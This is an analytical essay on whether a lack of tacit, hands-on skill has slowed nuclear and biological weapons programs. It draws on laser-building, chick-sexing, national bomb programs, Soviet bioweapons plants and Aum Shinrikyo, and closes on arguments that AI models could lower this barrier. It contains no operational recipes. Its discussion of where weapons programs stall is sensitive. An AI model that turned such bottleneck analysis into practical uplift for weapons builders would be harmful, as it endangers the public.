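# Will automation end the need for skilled people in weapons work?

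## What is tacit skill, and how can it limit weapons work?

Tacit knowledge, or tacit skill, is know-how that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody could. People usually learn it by practising beside someone who already has it. Explicit knowledge is what one person can write down and another can use from the page alone. Building a nuclear or biological weapon takes both. Most of the explicit knowledge behind a nuclear weapon is already available, as Carrigan (2007) pointed out in *Learning to build the bomb*, so a new program's harder problem is acquiring the tacit knowledge.

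The expertise barrier is the extent to which a lack of skilled people stops, slows or spoils an attempt to build something dangerous. AI systems that coach beginners, laboratories where robots carry out the experiments, and automated factories are all relevant to it, because each offers a way to get a result without years of hands-on practice.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who turned to philosophy, gave the idea its name. *The Tacit Dimension*, his 1966 book reissued in 2009, starts from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives everyday examples. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of it. Most people can pick out a familiar face at a glance, yet any description they gave would fit millions of others.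 The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could put together a likeness, and even that likeness was only one clue among several.

Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and merely relies on its parts. A batsman, for example, watches the ball, and misses if he looks at the bat. Polanyi agreed that filming a skill and picking out its movements helps in training, but he held that a pupil who has learned every fragment must still find the knack of putting them together. He also accepted that teachers pass skills on by pointing and instructing, but said pupils must work out the rest by their own effort, and so discover something the teacher could not tell them. He conceded that people can make some tacit knowledge explicit by turning their attention to the parts.

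Polanyi had a political reason to draw the line where he did. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), he wanted to show that governments could not plan science, since they could never have the knowledge that working scientists have. That is some reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whom Carrigan quotes, define tacit knowledge more practically, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter because a patient enough tutor, human or otherwise, could eventually write down know-how that is merely unwritten, but would need another way to teach know-how that cannot be written.

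### The laser builders

The best-known evidence comes from a study of lasers, not weapons. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at ordinary atmospheric pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how others learned to build one. He interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and then did the same at five laboratories in North America.

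Several people he spoke to had tried to get a laser working from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with preprints and internal reports. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Twice, scientists told him they had tried and failed to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser.

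Visits often failed too, at least the first time, because the hosts did not know which features of their own laser mattered. One member of the Canadian laboratory could see why another group's laser worked only because, with his long experience, he noticed a component that everyone then thought insignificant. One later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, yet the American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors. In a later summary, quoted on the website Commoncog, Collins wrote that even papers this detailed were not enough for people who had spent no time with a successful builder.

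Collins acknowledged that he had picked a favorable case for studying tacit skill. The field was new, so nobody had picked up its tricks as a student, and the work was done at the laboratory bench, where know-how is easiest to see. An older technique would probably have been easier to learn from written descriptions.

### Weak, somatic and communal

Tacit knowledge is a loose term, and analysts of weapons programs usually divide it into types. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) uses a division that Revill and Jefferson had adapted from Collins's later work.

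*Weak* tacit knowledge could be written down but usually is not, or is hard to find. For example, a cook might write "bake for forty minutes" and forget to mention that her oven runs hot, which one more sentence in the recipe would fix.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as touch, timing or a trained eye. A potter can feel when the wall of a bowl is about to collapse. She can describe that feeling, but her listener will still have to practice, and ruin some bowls, to learn to recognize it.

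*Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to a team or organization, and no single member has all of it. For example, a hundred excellent musicians who have never met will sound ragged at their first rehearsal, even with the same score as an established orchestra. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) adds in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that this knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up, since each person leaves with only their own share.

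Collins uses the term "collective" more broadly. According to Taber's (2013) review, *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Collins places collective knowledge in society at large, whose members' brains are linked rather like the neurones within one brain. Collins expects this social kind, not the orchestra's, to resist automation.

The three kinds are not ordered by difficulty. Some bodily skills can be learned in a week, while a piece of weak tacit knowledge may be out of reach if the only person who has it is dead or unwilling to talk. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), written for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak therefore sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Routine manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue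 that people make the barrier look higher than it is by lumping these skills together.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the opposite complaint. She argues that analysts reduce tacit knowledge to laboratory tips, which are the weak kind, and then conclude that AI can supply it. The two complaints are compatible. "Tacit knowledge" is a poor measure of a barrier, and any claim about how high the barrier is should name the skill, the learner and the help the learner has.

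### How researchers tell that it is there

Nobody can observe tacit knowledge directly, so researchers infer it, mostly from two signs that are not very reliable. Either experts cannot state the rules they follow, or competent people fail when they try to reproduce something from documents.

Chick sexing is the standard example of a skill whose experts cannot state their rules. Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males on the day they hatch, when the sexes look almost identical. Professional sexers do this by inspecting a tiny structure on the chick's underside. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide.

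Someone else could put at least part of the skill into words. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to mark on photographs where he looked. From his marks they worked out a simple difference in shape, which they explained on a single sheet of instructions. Beginners who judged 18 photographs scored 60.5%, little better than guessing. After about a minute with the sheet, they scored 84%. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. A comparison group without instructions did slightly worse on its second try. The instructed beginners also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals, and the picture-by-picture correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

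So an expert may have left a skill unexplained only because nobody has asked the right question. The result is limited, though, because the test used photographs, mostly of rare and difficult types, while a professional can manipulate a live chick to get a clearer view. At work, the professionals sorted nearly a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. They estimated that they had needed two or three months to reach 95%, and years to reach their best. One minute of reading taught the beginners where to look and what to look for, but Biederman and Shiffrar did not test them on live chicks.

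The sign can also mislead in the other direction, because an expert may confidently state a rule that she doesn't actually follow, like Polanyi's cyclist with her wrong theory of balance.

Failed attempts at copying are better evidence of tacit skill than what people say about their work, because they show what people can do. But *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) lists other reasons that copying can fail, including clumsiness, the wrong equipment, the wrong specimens, and details that an author left out for lack of space or withheld on purpose. The laser builders certainly withheld information, and one told Collins that he had given "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". This is ordinary secrecy, which a leak or a more open colleague would overcome.

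The sapphire case shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a failed replication. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an extraordinarily long time once set ringing. Western laboratories could not reproduce the measurement, and some doubted it. In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow and left a crystal behind. The Glasgow group worked on that crystal for three weeks but could not reproduce the result. The Russian later checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said, so what looked like a lack of tacit skill may have been at least partly a problem with the crystal.

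He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after they had worked together for one more week, the measurement succeeded. Skill was still part of the explanation. The method also worked on American-grown sapphire, and a member of the Glasgow group later repeated it at Stanford without any Russians present.

Successful copying is ambiguous too. A group that builds something from documents may have succeeded only because it was skilled enough to reinvent the know-how the documents left out. Collins did not rule this out for the laser.

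### What a missing skill does to a project

A missing skill can stop a project, delay it, or lower the quality of the result. All three happened to the laser builders. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run or work out why, and gave up. Trouble making one part led to a loss of perhaps six months and £2,000, which Collins thought the laboratories could have avoided by talking to each other. One scientist explained that laboratories seldom showed visitors their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five.

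Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge usually delays a nuclear weapons program but is unlikely to stop it, and he calls it a "show slower". A program without that knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He has in mind states with money, time and a civilian nuclear industry. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writing about biological weapons, argues more categorically that if one of the several stores of knowledge is missing, even experts will find it very difficult or impossible to repeat past work. The two differ partly because they are writing about different weapons and different builders. The same missing skill may delay a government by three years but end a small group's project.

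Delay also ends a project when money or patience runs out, and patience depends partly on knowing that the goal is achievable. A physicist told Collins that a helium-neon laser is so hard to get working that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. Unlike the first builders, everyone who sets out to build a nuclear weapon today knows that it can work.

People most easily forget that tacit skill affects the quality of the result. A laser that runs one day in five is useless to a manufacturer but may be good enough for a physicist with one experiment to do. A lack of tacit skill is therefore less of a barrier to a builder who will accept a lower-quality result.

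### How a need for skill ends

People can teach a tacit skill faster, build it into a machine, or redesign the task so that nobody needs it, and all three have happened in chick sexing.

The one-page sheet made chick sexing faster to teach. More recently, in July 2026, The Poultry Site's *Canadian firms launch world's earliest in-ovo egg sexing system* reported on a machine that determines a chick's sex from the fourth day of incubation. It uses hyperspectral imaging, which records many more bands of light than the eye can see. Breeders have also changed the chicks themselves. Jacob's *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* describes how they cross a fast-feathering male with a slow-feathering female, so that male and female chicks hatch with visibly different wing feathers. Sorting these chicks still takes some training, but much less than the old method, which very few schools now teach.

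The laser builders also did some redesigning. One laboratory could not machine a part to the shape its source had specified. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, with complete success. The laser therefore did not require that machining skill, and years spent teaching it better would have been wasted.

In practice the three ways overlap. The makers of the egg scanner moved the decision to before the chick hatches, so the machine doesn't need to imitate a sexer's hands and eyes. Collins likewise counts "turnkey" equipment as one of several ways a difficult experiment becomes routine, along with better scientific understanding and the spread of skill from person to person. Some laboratory techniques that once depended on one gifted technician have already become routine through black-boxing, which means building the skill into a kit or machine. The ways also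 differ in who ends up with the skill. Teaching gives it to more people, a machine leaves it with whoever designs and maintains the machine, and the feather method works only for a hatchery whose breeder has made the right cross.

AI tutoring is an attempt to teach skills faster. Robotic laboratories and automated factories are attempts to build skill into machines, and AI design tools might find a redesign equivalent to the banister rail. The question for weapons work is how far these methods can go with each kind of tacit knowledge, and whether they would turn a complete stop into a delay, shorten a delay, or remove the need for skilled people. The expertise barrier is permanent only if the work depends on know-how that cannot be taught, built into machines or designed around, and the builders cannot make do with a worse result.

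## How much did missing skill slow nuclear weapons programs?

By 1995, five countries had followed the United States in setting off a nuclear explosion, and experts widely agreed that three more had been able to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a lack of skill had still been a significant obstacle. They wanted to know whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented, meaning that the world would lose the ability to build them. The answer depended on how much of that ability came from tacit knowledge.

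If documents are enough, they reasoned, a country with the right material and a full description of a working bomb should be able to copy it fairly easily. If tacit knowledge matters, a country that has the description but has never worked with the bomb's builders will have to recreate their know-how, which could take as long as it did the first time and may produce a slightly different weapon.

### Copies that took longer than the original

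The first atomic bombs were harder to build than the physicists expected. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) retold a story from the physicist Edward Teller. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised him not to join Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, because the job would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

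Even so, the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program, took only about three years, and no later program with reliable dates was as quick. These dates come from *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), which reprints the 1995 study almost unchanged. The comparison leaves out Israel and Pakistan because their dates are too uncertain.

| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Years | Design help from an earlier program |
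|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier program existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unclear |

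The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a country working from documents. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet designers, was already working on his own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The scientists also knew little about manufacturing, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as Khariton's deputy to run it.

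Khariton was talking about his own laboratory and had reason to stress how much it had done for itself. His colleague Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote at the time that espionage had let them "bypass many very labor-intensive phases." The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported historian David Holloway's view that stolen secrets saved the Soviet program months or even years. Even with the documents, the country needed four years and people able to use them. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway said that the Soviet Union had built a strong community of physicists in the 1920s and 1930s. He thought they could have made progress without the spies, but more slowly.

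British scientists had helped to start the wartime bomb project, and more than twenty of them had worked at Los Alamos, but a 1946 American law ended the collaboration. They had to leave their written records behind, so they put together a manual from memory. Klaus Fuchs, who had not yet been exposed as a Soviet spy, remembered the most. The British planned to copy the American bomb exactly, for what one of them called "the safe feeling" of making something known to work. But they changed the design in 1950 and again in 1951, and spent the last year rushing to solve problems before the test. A 1944 plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's postwar atomic research. By the start of 1952, the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

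Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, even though it had more contact with experienced people, which suggests that such contact was not the main factor. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that other British agencies were reluctant to release skilled staff, and that Britain had less to spend on producing the material for a bomb. Britain's Los Alamos veterans also had gaps in their knowledge, since nobody had worked in every part of the laboratory, and they knew what the finished weapon looked like but not how to make all of it. Dennis concludes from the two cases that tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew".

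China had very little outside help with designing its bomb. The Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers but broke a promise to supply a prototype bomb. Chinese colleagues remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". China still tested a bomb in 1964, four years after the last Soviet experts went home.

### Livermore and Pakistan

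A new American laboratory had a similar problem, even though foreign secrecy was not an obstacle. The United States set up Livermore in September 1952 as its second weapons laboratory. Its staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both fizzled, and the first left its own test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test the next year gave less than a tenth of the expected yield, and Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

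Livermore is a useful case because it could draw on the American stock of bomb material. It therefore spent the two and a half years it needed on design and testing, whereas every foreign program also had to produce its material. But Livermore's leaders had chosen to do something different from Los Alamos, so the failures show how little the documents helped with a new design. They don't show that Livermore would have failed to reproduce an old one.

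The foreign programs, which were more cautious, all seem to have succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their argument. North Korea later became an exception, with a poor first test in 2006. MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that tacit knowledge seemed to matter less after the first bomb. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had.

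Pakistan reportedly received more explicit help than any of these countries. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that China had successfully tested. Dennis, relying on news reports, adds that China also supplied enough material for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan still needed several years to master the design, and Dennis thinks China's help did little to speed up the program. One American official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". The case is poorly documented because both governments kept their dealings secret, so the account depends on officials and reporters.

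Carrigan found that successful states nearly always relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad in civilian nuclear work. As a way to learn, such training fell somewhere between a stolen blueprint and a colleague from a weapons laboratory. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and one of them went on to run the country's Atomic Energy Board. Another future head of the board worked on a German reactor program. These scientists brought home experience in related fields and had to work out the rest themselves. The mass recruitment of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists that Western governments feared after 1991 never happened, although Dennis thinks Iran brought in at least one.

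### Ten years to train a designer

According to Dennis, the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only 50 people at that level. During that training, designers acquire what they call judgment, the ability to tell whether a small change to a design will matter. These figures don't include the people who machined the parts and assembled the weapons, who also had tacit skills.

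MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, could not replace judgment. Many of them had a motive to say this, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and such a ban is easier to accept if computers can replace judgment. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to.

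A pause in testing that began in 1958 partly supports the designers' view. During three years without tests, some senior staff left and those who remained came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated how aging affected the weapons, which put many of them in doubt.

But the ten-year figure is a poor guide to what a new nuclear state needs. American designers worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. Physically larger and simpler designs are more forgiving, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the need for judgment is more debatable for them. Dennis expects missing tacit knowledge to slow a new nuclear state but seldom to stop it, so he values the delay for the time it gives other governments to try diplomacy or economic pressure.

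### Three physicists and a library

Livermore's Nth Country Experiment looks like a direct test of how far explicit knowledge can go. The laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a "credible" nuclear weapon from published sources alone. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that has published the surviving records, they were David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, all recent PhDs. Dobson and Pipkorn began in the spring of 1964. Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory in 1966.

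They could use the laboratory's computers but no secret information. They could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give anything away. The managers had allowed one year, but the work took three years part-time and added up to about three person-years. It ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", in which the laboratory's experts assessed the design on paper.

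It is hard to tell how well the design would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, had told the team it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, objected in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that this remembered remark was the best evidence of success anyone had. Censors had removed most of the official critique, and in the remaining lines the reviewers wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

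Two documents that the National Security Archive has since published suggest that the experiment was more likely to have succeeded than he allowed. One is a State Department notice calling the design "workable", and the other records Frank telling officials that the experiment had succeeded. Both are probably based on Livermore's own judgment, and the details behind it are still secret.

Nobody built the weapon. The project's report estimated that a real country would need plants costing about $60 million, several hundred staff and about $10 million a year, and would spend most of the money on the bomb material. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank didn't think so, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also said most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to pass on than blueprints.

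The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few very able people can make good progress on a design on paper without a teacher, but it provides little evidence about the manufacturing that delayed the Soviet and British teams. It also concerned countries, which would want a militarily useful weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that someone who already had the material and would settle for a crude device might take a much shorter route. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that this was possible. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, according to which the work would need people with experience in several separate fields.

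### A skill that many countries could teach themselves

The strongest case against a lasting expertise barrier comes from producing nuclear material. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. He concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic version without foreign help or controlled goods. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports his view that technology was once a barrier but gradually stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s.

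An ordinary engineering workforce could eventually do what had once taken specialists, without any breakthrough in how people learn the work. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes Kemp's explanation that the technology had stood still while countries' own abilities "have steadily grown over the last half-century". In Kemp's history, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with what he calls a minimum of technical and human resources. Jenkins, formerly Britain's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts the number that managed without outside help at 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Jenkins adds that Kemp still sees some value in export controls, because a country that cannot buy the technology has to spend time developing it and fixing the problems.

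Kemp's findings conflict less with MacKenzie and Spinardi's than they first appear to. A country that develops a centrifuge without outside help still has to acquire the tacit knowledge by trial and error, and Kemp argues that most countries can now do this. His list includes Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries to draw on, and he was writing about governments, so the result does not carry over to small groups. Centrifuges are also only one part of a weapons program. Most of the countries that could have gone on to build a bomb held back by choice, not for lack of skill, and Kemp attributes that choice largely to their economic and security ties and to international disapproval of nuclear weapons.

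### Materials, managers and politics

The dates in the table reflect much more than skill. Apart from Livermore, every program had to make its own bomb material as well as design the weapon, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that their evidence cannot support any statement of the form "it takes x months or years" to design a nuclear weapon. The programs also differed in urgency and money. Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, and by 1951 the Soviet project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them finding or mining uranium. In August 1945 the country had no assured source of uranium. Holloway reports that one hidden stock, which Khariton helped to find in Germany, saved a year on the first experimental reactor, so a shortage of material could delay a program as much as a shortage of skill.

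Management is the other main rival explanation. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) blames the slowdown in nuclear weapons programs on leaders who bullied their scientists and let politics into technical decisions. He counted seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. Nuclear know-how was spreading all that time, so programs should have become faster if a lack of know-how had been the main obstacle. Hymans doesn't think export controls explain the slowdown either, because governments only began to enforce them seriously in the 1990s, at least 20 years after it started.

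Three successes are too few for a reliable average, and the later countries may also have started with fewer skilled people. Hymans replies that wealth was not the deciding factor, since China succeeded during a famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. This only partly answers the objection, because a rich country can still be short of experienced engineers.

Iraq fits both explanations. Hymans describes how Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the program in the mid-1980s, set scientists against each other and made them repeat work that others had finished. In 1987 Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long he needed to build a first working machine. Obeidi thought he needed two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the machine broke on its first run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no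 weapons-grade uranium.

MacKenzie and Spinardi examined whether purchases could replace tacit knowledge in the same program. Iraq had bought much of the specialized equipment it needed and relevant computer programs, and had searched the published literature thoroughly. It still had to develop much of the technology itself, and they quote an assessment that its weak point was a "lack of skilled personnel". The two accounts describe much the same failure. People recreate missing know-how through trial and error, and a team with 45 days and a frightened leader has no time to make errors and learn from them.

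Libya achieved even less with its purchases. It bought all the goods that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had to sell but could not "put them together and make them work", according to a 2005 American government report. After Libya gave up its program in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as the exceptions to his argument that technology no longer holds countries back. He says running a research and development program remains difficult, and he thinks controls on technology can still make it harder for a government that is already bad at it.

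## How much has missing skill held back biological weapons?

The effect of missing skill should be easier to see in biological weapons than in nuclear weapons, where the difficulty of getting bomb material also holds programs back. Much of the equipment for biological weapons is on general sale because universities, hospitals and drug companies use it too, and much of the science is published. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, argued in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that if materials, equipment and published science were enough, more governments and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

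She examined five programs and interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. By her account, none of the five got results that matched its spending.

| Program | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Several weapons, but not the new generation it wanted |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs |
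| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

These sums also paid for buildings, salaries and equipment, so they only roughly measure the cost of missing skill. Better evidence comes from cases where one group of scientists tried to hand a finished weapon to another.

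### Five years at Stepnogorsk

Biopreparat, a network of Soviet weapons institutes, had one of its production plants in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. According to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, a directorate of the defense ministry supervised the network. The plant was supposed to manufacture a weapon that scientists at an institute in Russia had designed.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the story in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. The plant received a sample and 400 pages of documents, but its staff tried for two years and failed. The weapon's designers then came to Kazakhstan to work with them, and together they took three more years to produce a version that differed from the original.

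The case is unusually informative because the plant had nearly everything a would-be copier normally lacks: full documents, a sample, government money and trained staff. The designers worked for the same government, so they had much less reason to withhold information than the laser builders did. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a second Soviet weapon, which went to a different plant, also needed its designers on site.

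Three of the five years were spent on experiments after the experts arrived. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that the visitors filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but everyone then had to adapt the process to the plant's equipment, its people and the local conditions. If she is right, a perfect teacher on the first day might have prevented the two years of failure, but not the three years of experiments. Dennis similarly wrote that builders of the bomb had to reinvent tacit knowledge.

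The story depends largely on what participants remembered decades later, and it concerns production for an army, which has demanding standards. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, another study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that a "militarily useful" weapon takes more than money, recipes and equipment.

Even excellent scientists had to learn weapons work. When the Soviet Union set up the Vector institute in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from nearby Novosibirsk. They spent their first five years learning techniques that civilian laboratories did not use, and weapons scientists from another institute trained them. Veterans of the American program told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough, although they could draw on the country's best universities. The Americans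 had started from nothing, so the difference may roughly indicate how much time experienced teachers save. But both groups were judging their own progress, probably by different standards.

### Who holds the know-how

According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an organization's knowledge lies in its habits and division of work as well as in documents, personal skills and a team's communal knowledge. Habits include which problems people report and whom they ask for help, and the division of work determines whether a discovery in one department reaches another. A group that hires one expert or steals one set of documents therefore gets only part of what it needs.

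A civilian case she described to Hear This Idea shows how a skill can depend on where someone uses it. A young researcher from Belgium spent about a year learning one technique from experts at a New York laboratory. By the end he could do it there, but he could not do it when he went home. His colleagues suspected a difference in local conditions, and the New York laboratory itself sometimes failed for reasons nobody understood. As with the sapphire crystals, it is difficult to separate the researcher's skill from the things he was working with.

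After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible, but she changed her mind about some institutes after studying how their staff worked. Where the important knowledge belonged to teams rather than individuals, the payments kept those teams together, often working on related problems, and so preserved the ability that the governments wanted to see disappear.

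### Secrecy makes learning harder

A secret program has to limit the close contact through which people pass on tacit knowledge, including open discussion of mistakes. Soviet authorities restricted contact between institutes so that nobody would know too much, and the program then had trouble when work moved from one institute to another.

Secrecy also affects who gets the jobs. A leader who fears informers chooses people he trusts, whether or not they are competent. Iraq replaced capable scientists with loyal ones, and a dentist ran one South African facility because he was loyal to the head of the program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that managers chosen for loyalty may impose still more secrecy to hide their failures. In the Soviet and Iraqi programs and in Aum Shinrikyo, leaders punished failure harshly, and some staff responded by reporting false results.

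All this is close to what Hymans found in nuclear programs, and he welcomed the book. But in a collection of reviews, Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), he asked how such a badly organized Soviet program could have reportedly produced hundreds of tons of biological agents. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits the country's long history of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans suggested that the program's size and disorder may even have helped, because its scientists could avoid interference from Moscow, while Iraqi scientists, in a much smaller program, could not avoid interference from Saddam Hussein.

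Hymans did not prove this, but his objection makes secrecy and bad management seem less reliable as obstacles. Secrecy stops people from learning from each other, but it may also protect some of them from a foolish leader. A country with enough trained scientists can apparently waste much of their ability and still produce something dangerous.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with poison gas in 1995, is the only terrorist group among the five cases. It was wealthy and spent six years and about $10 million trying to make biological weapons, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, it failed at every stage.

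Its staff were beginners. She told Hear This Idea that they had no useful expertise, and that even the head of the program, who had some background in biology, had trained in the wrong area. The group valued loyalty over competence, and fear and violence influenced its technical decisions. It moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji because it was worried about security, and Philip Egert, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, writes that it lost tacit knowledge in the move. It also lacked the support a government can give its scientists.

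The group's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to wonder whether Americans were calling these weapons easy to make as a trick to waste terrorists' time. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the deputy head of al-Qaeda, said his organization had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying the weapons were easy to produce. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that governments should instead talk about how difficult they are to produce, since exaggerating the danger may encourage people to try.

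Aum shows that money cannot simply replace skilled people. Its staff were untrained and its managers were bad, so it is less clear which problem was decisive. The interviewer at Hear This Idea worried that such programs fail because cults and dictators tend to be poor managers, and that a better-run group might do much better. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy pushes leaders to choose loyalty over competence, so even a good manager would face the problem. This is a reason to expect most secret groups to struggle, but it applies less to a few trained people who already trust each other, and none of her five cases was a group like that.

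### The case that the barrier is overrated

The most direct challenge comes from RAND, an American research organization. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI safety assessments have wrongly treated the need for tacit knowledge as reassuring. In an earlier version, from June 2025, they more bluntly call it a mistake to assume that developing these weapons requires tacit knowledge at all.

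Brent and McKelvey argue partly from definitions. The University of Virginia commentary *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that, as they use the term, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody can express it in words. They then argue that what people call tacit knowledge, or "hands-on skill", is a set of separate abilities rather than a single obstacle. These abilities include planning, obtaining supplies and solving problems, and they argue that an AI model could give useful written guidance on each.

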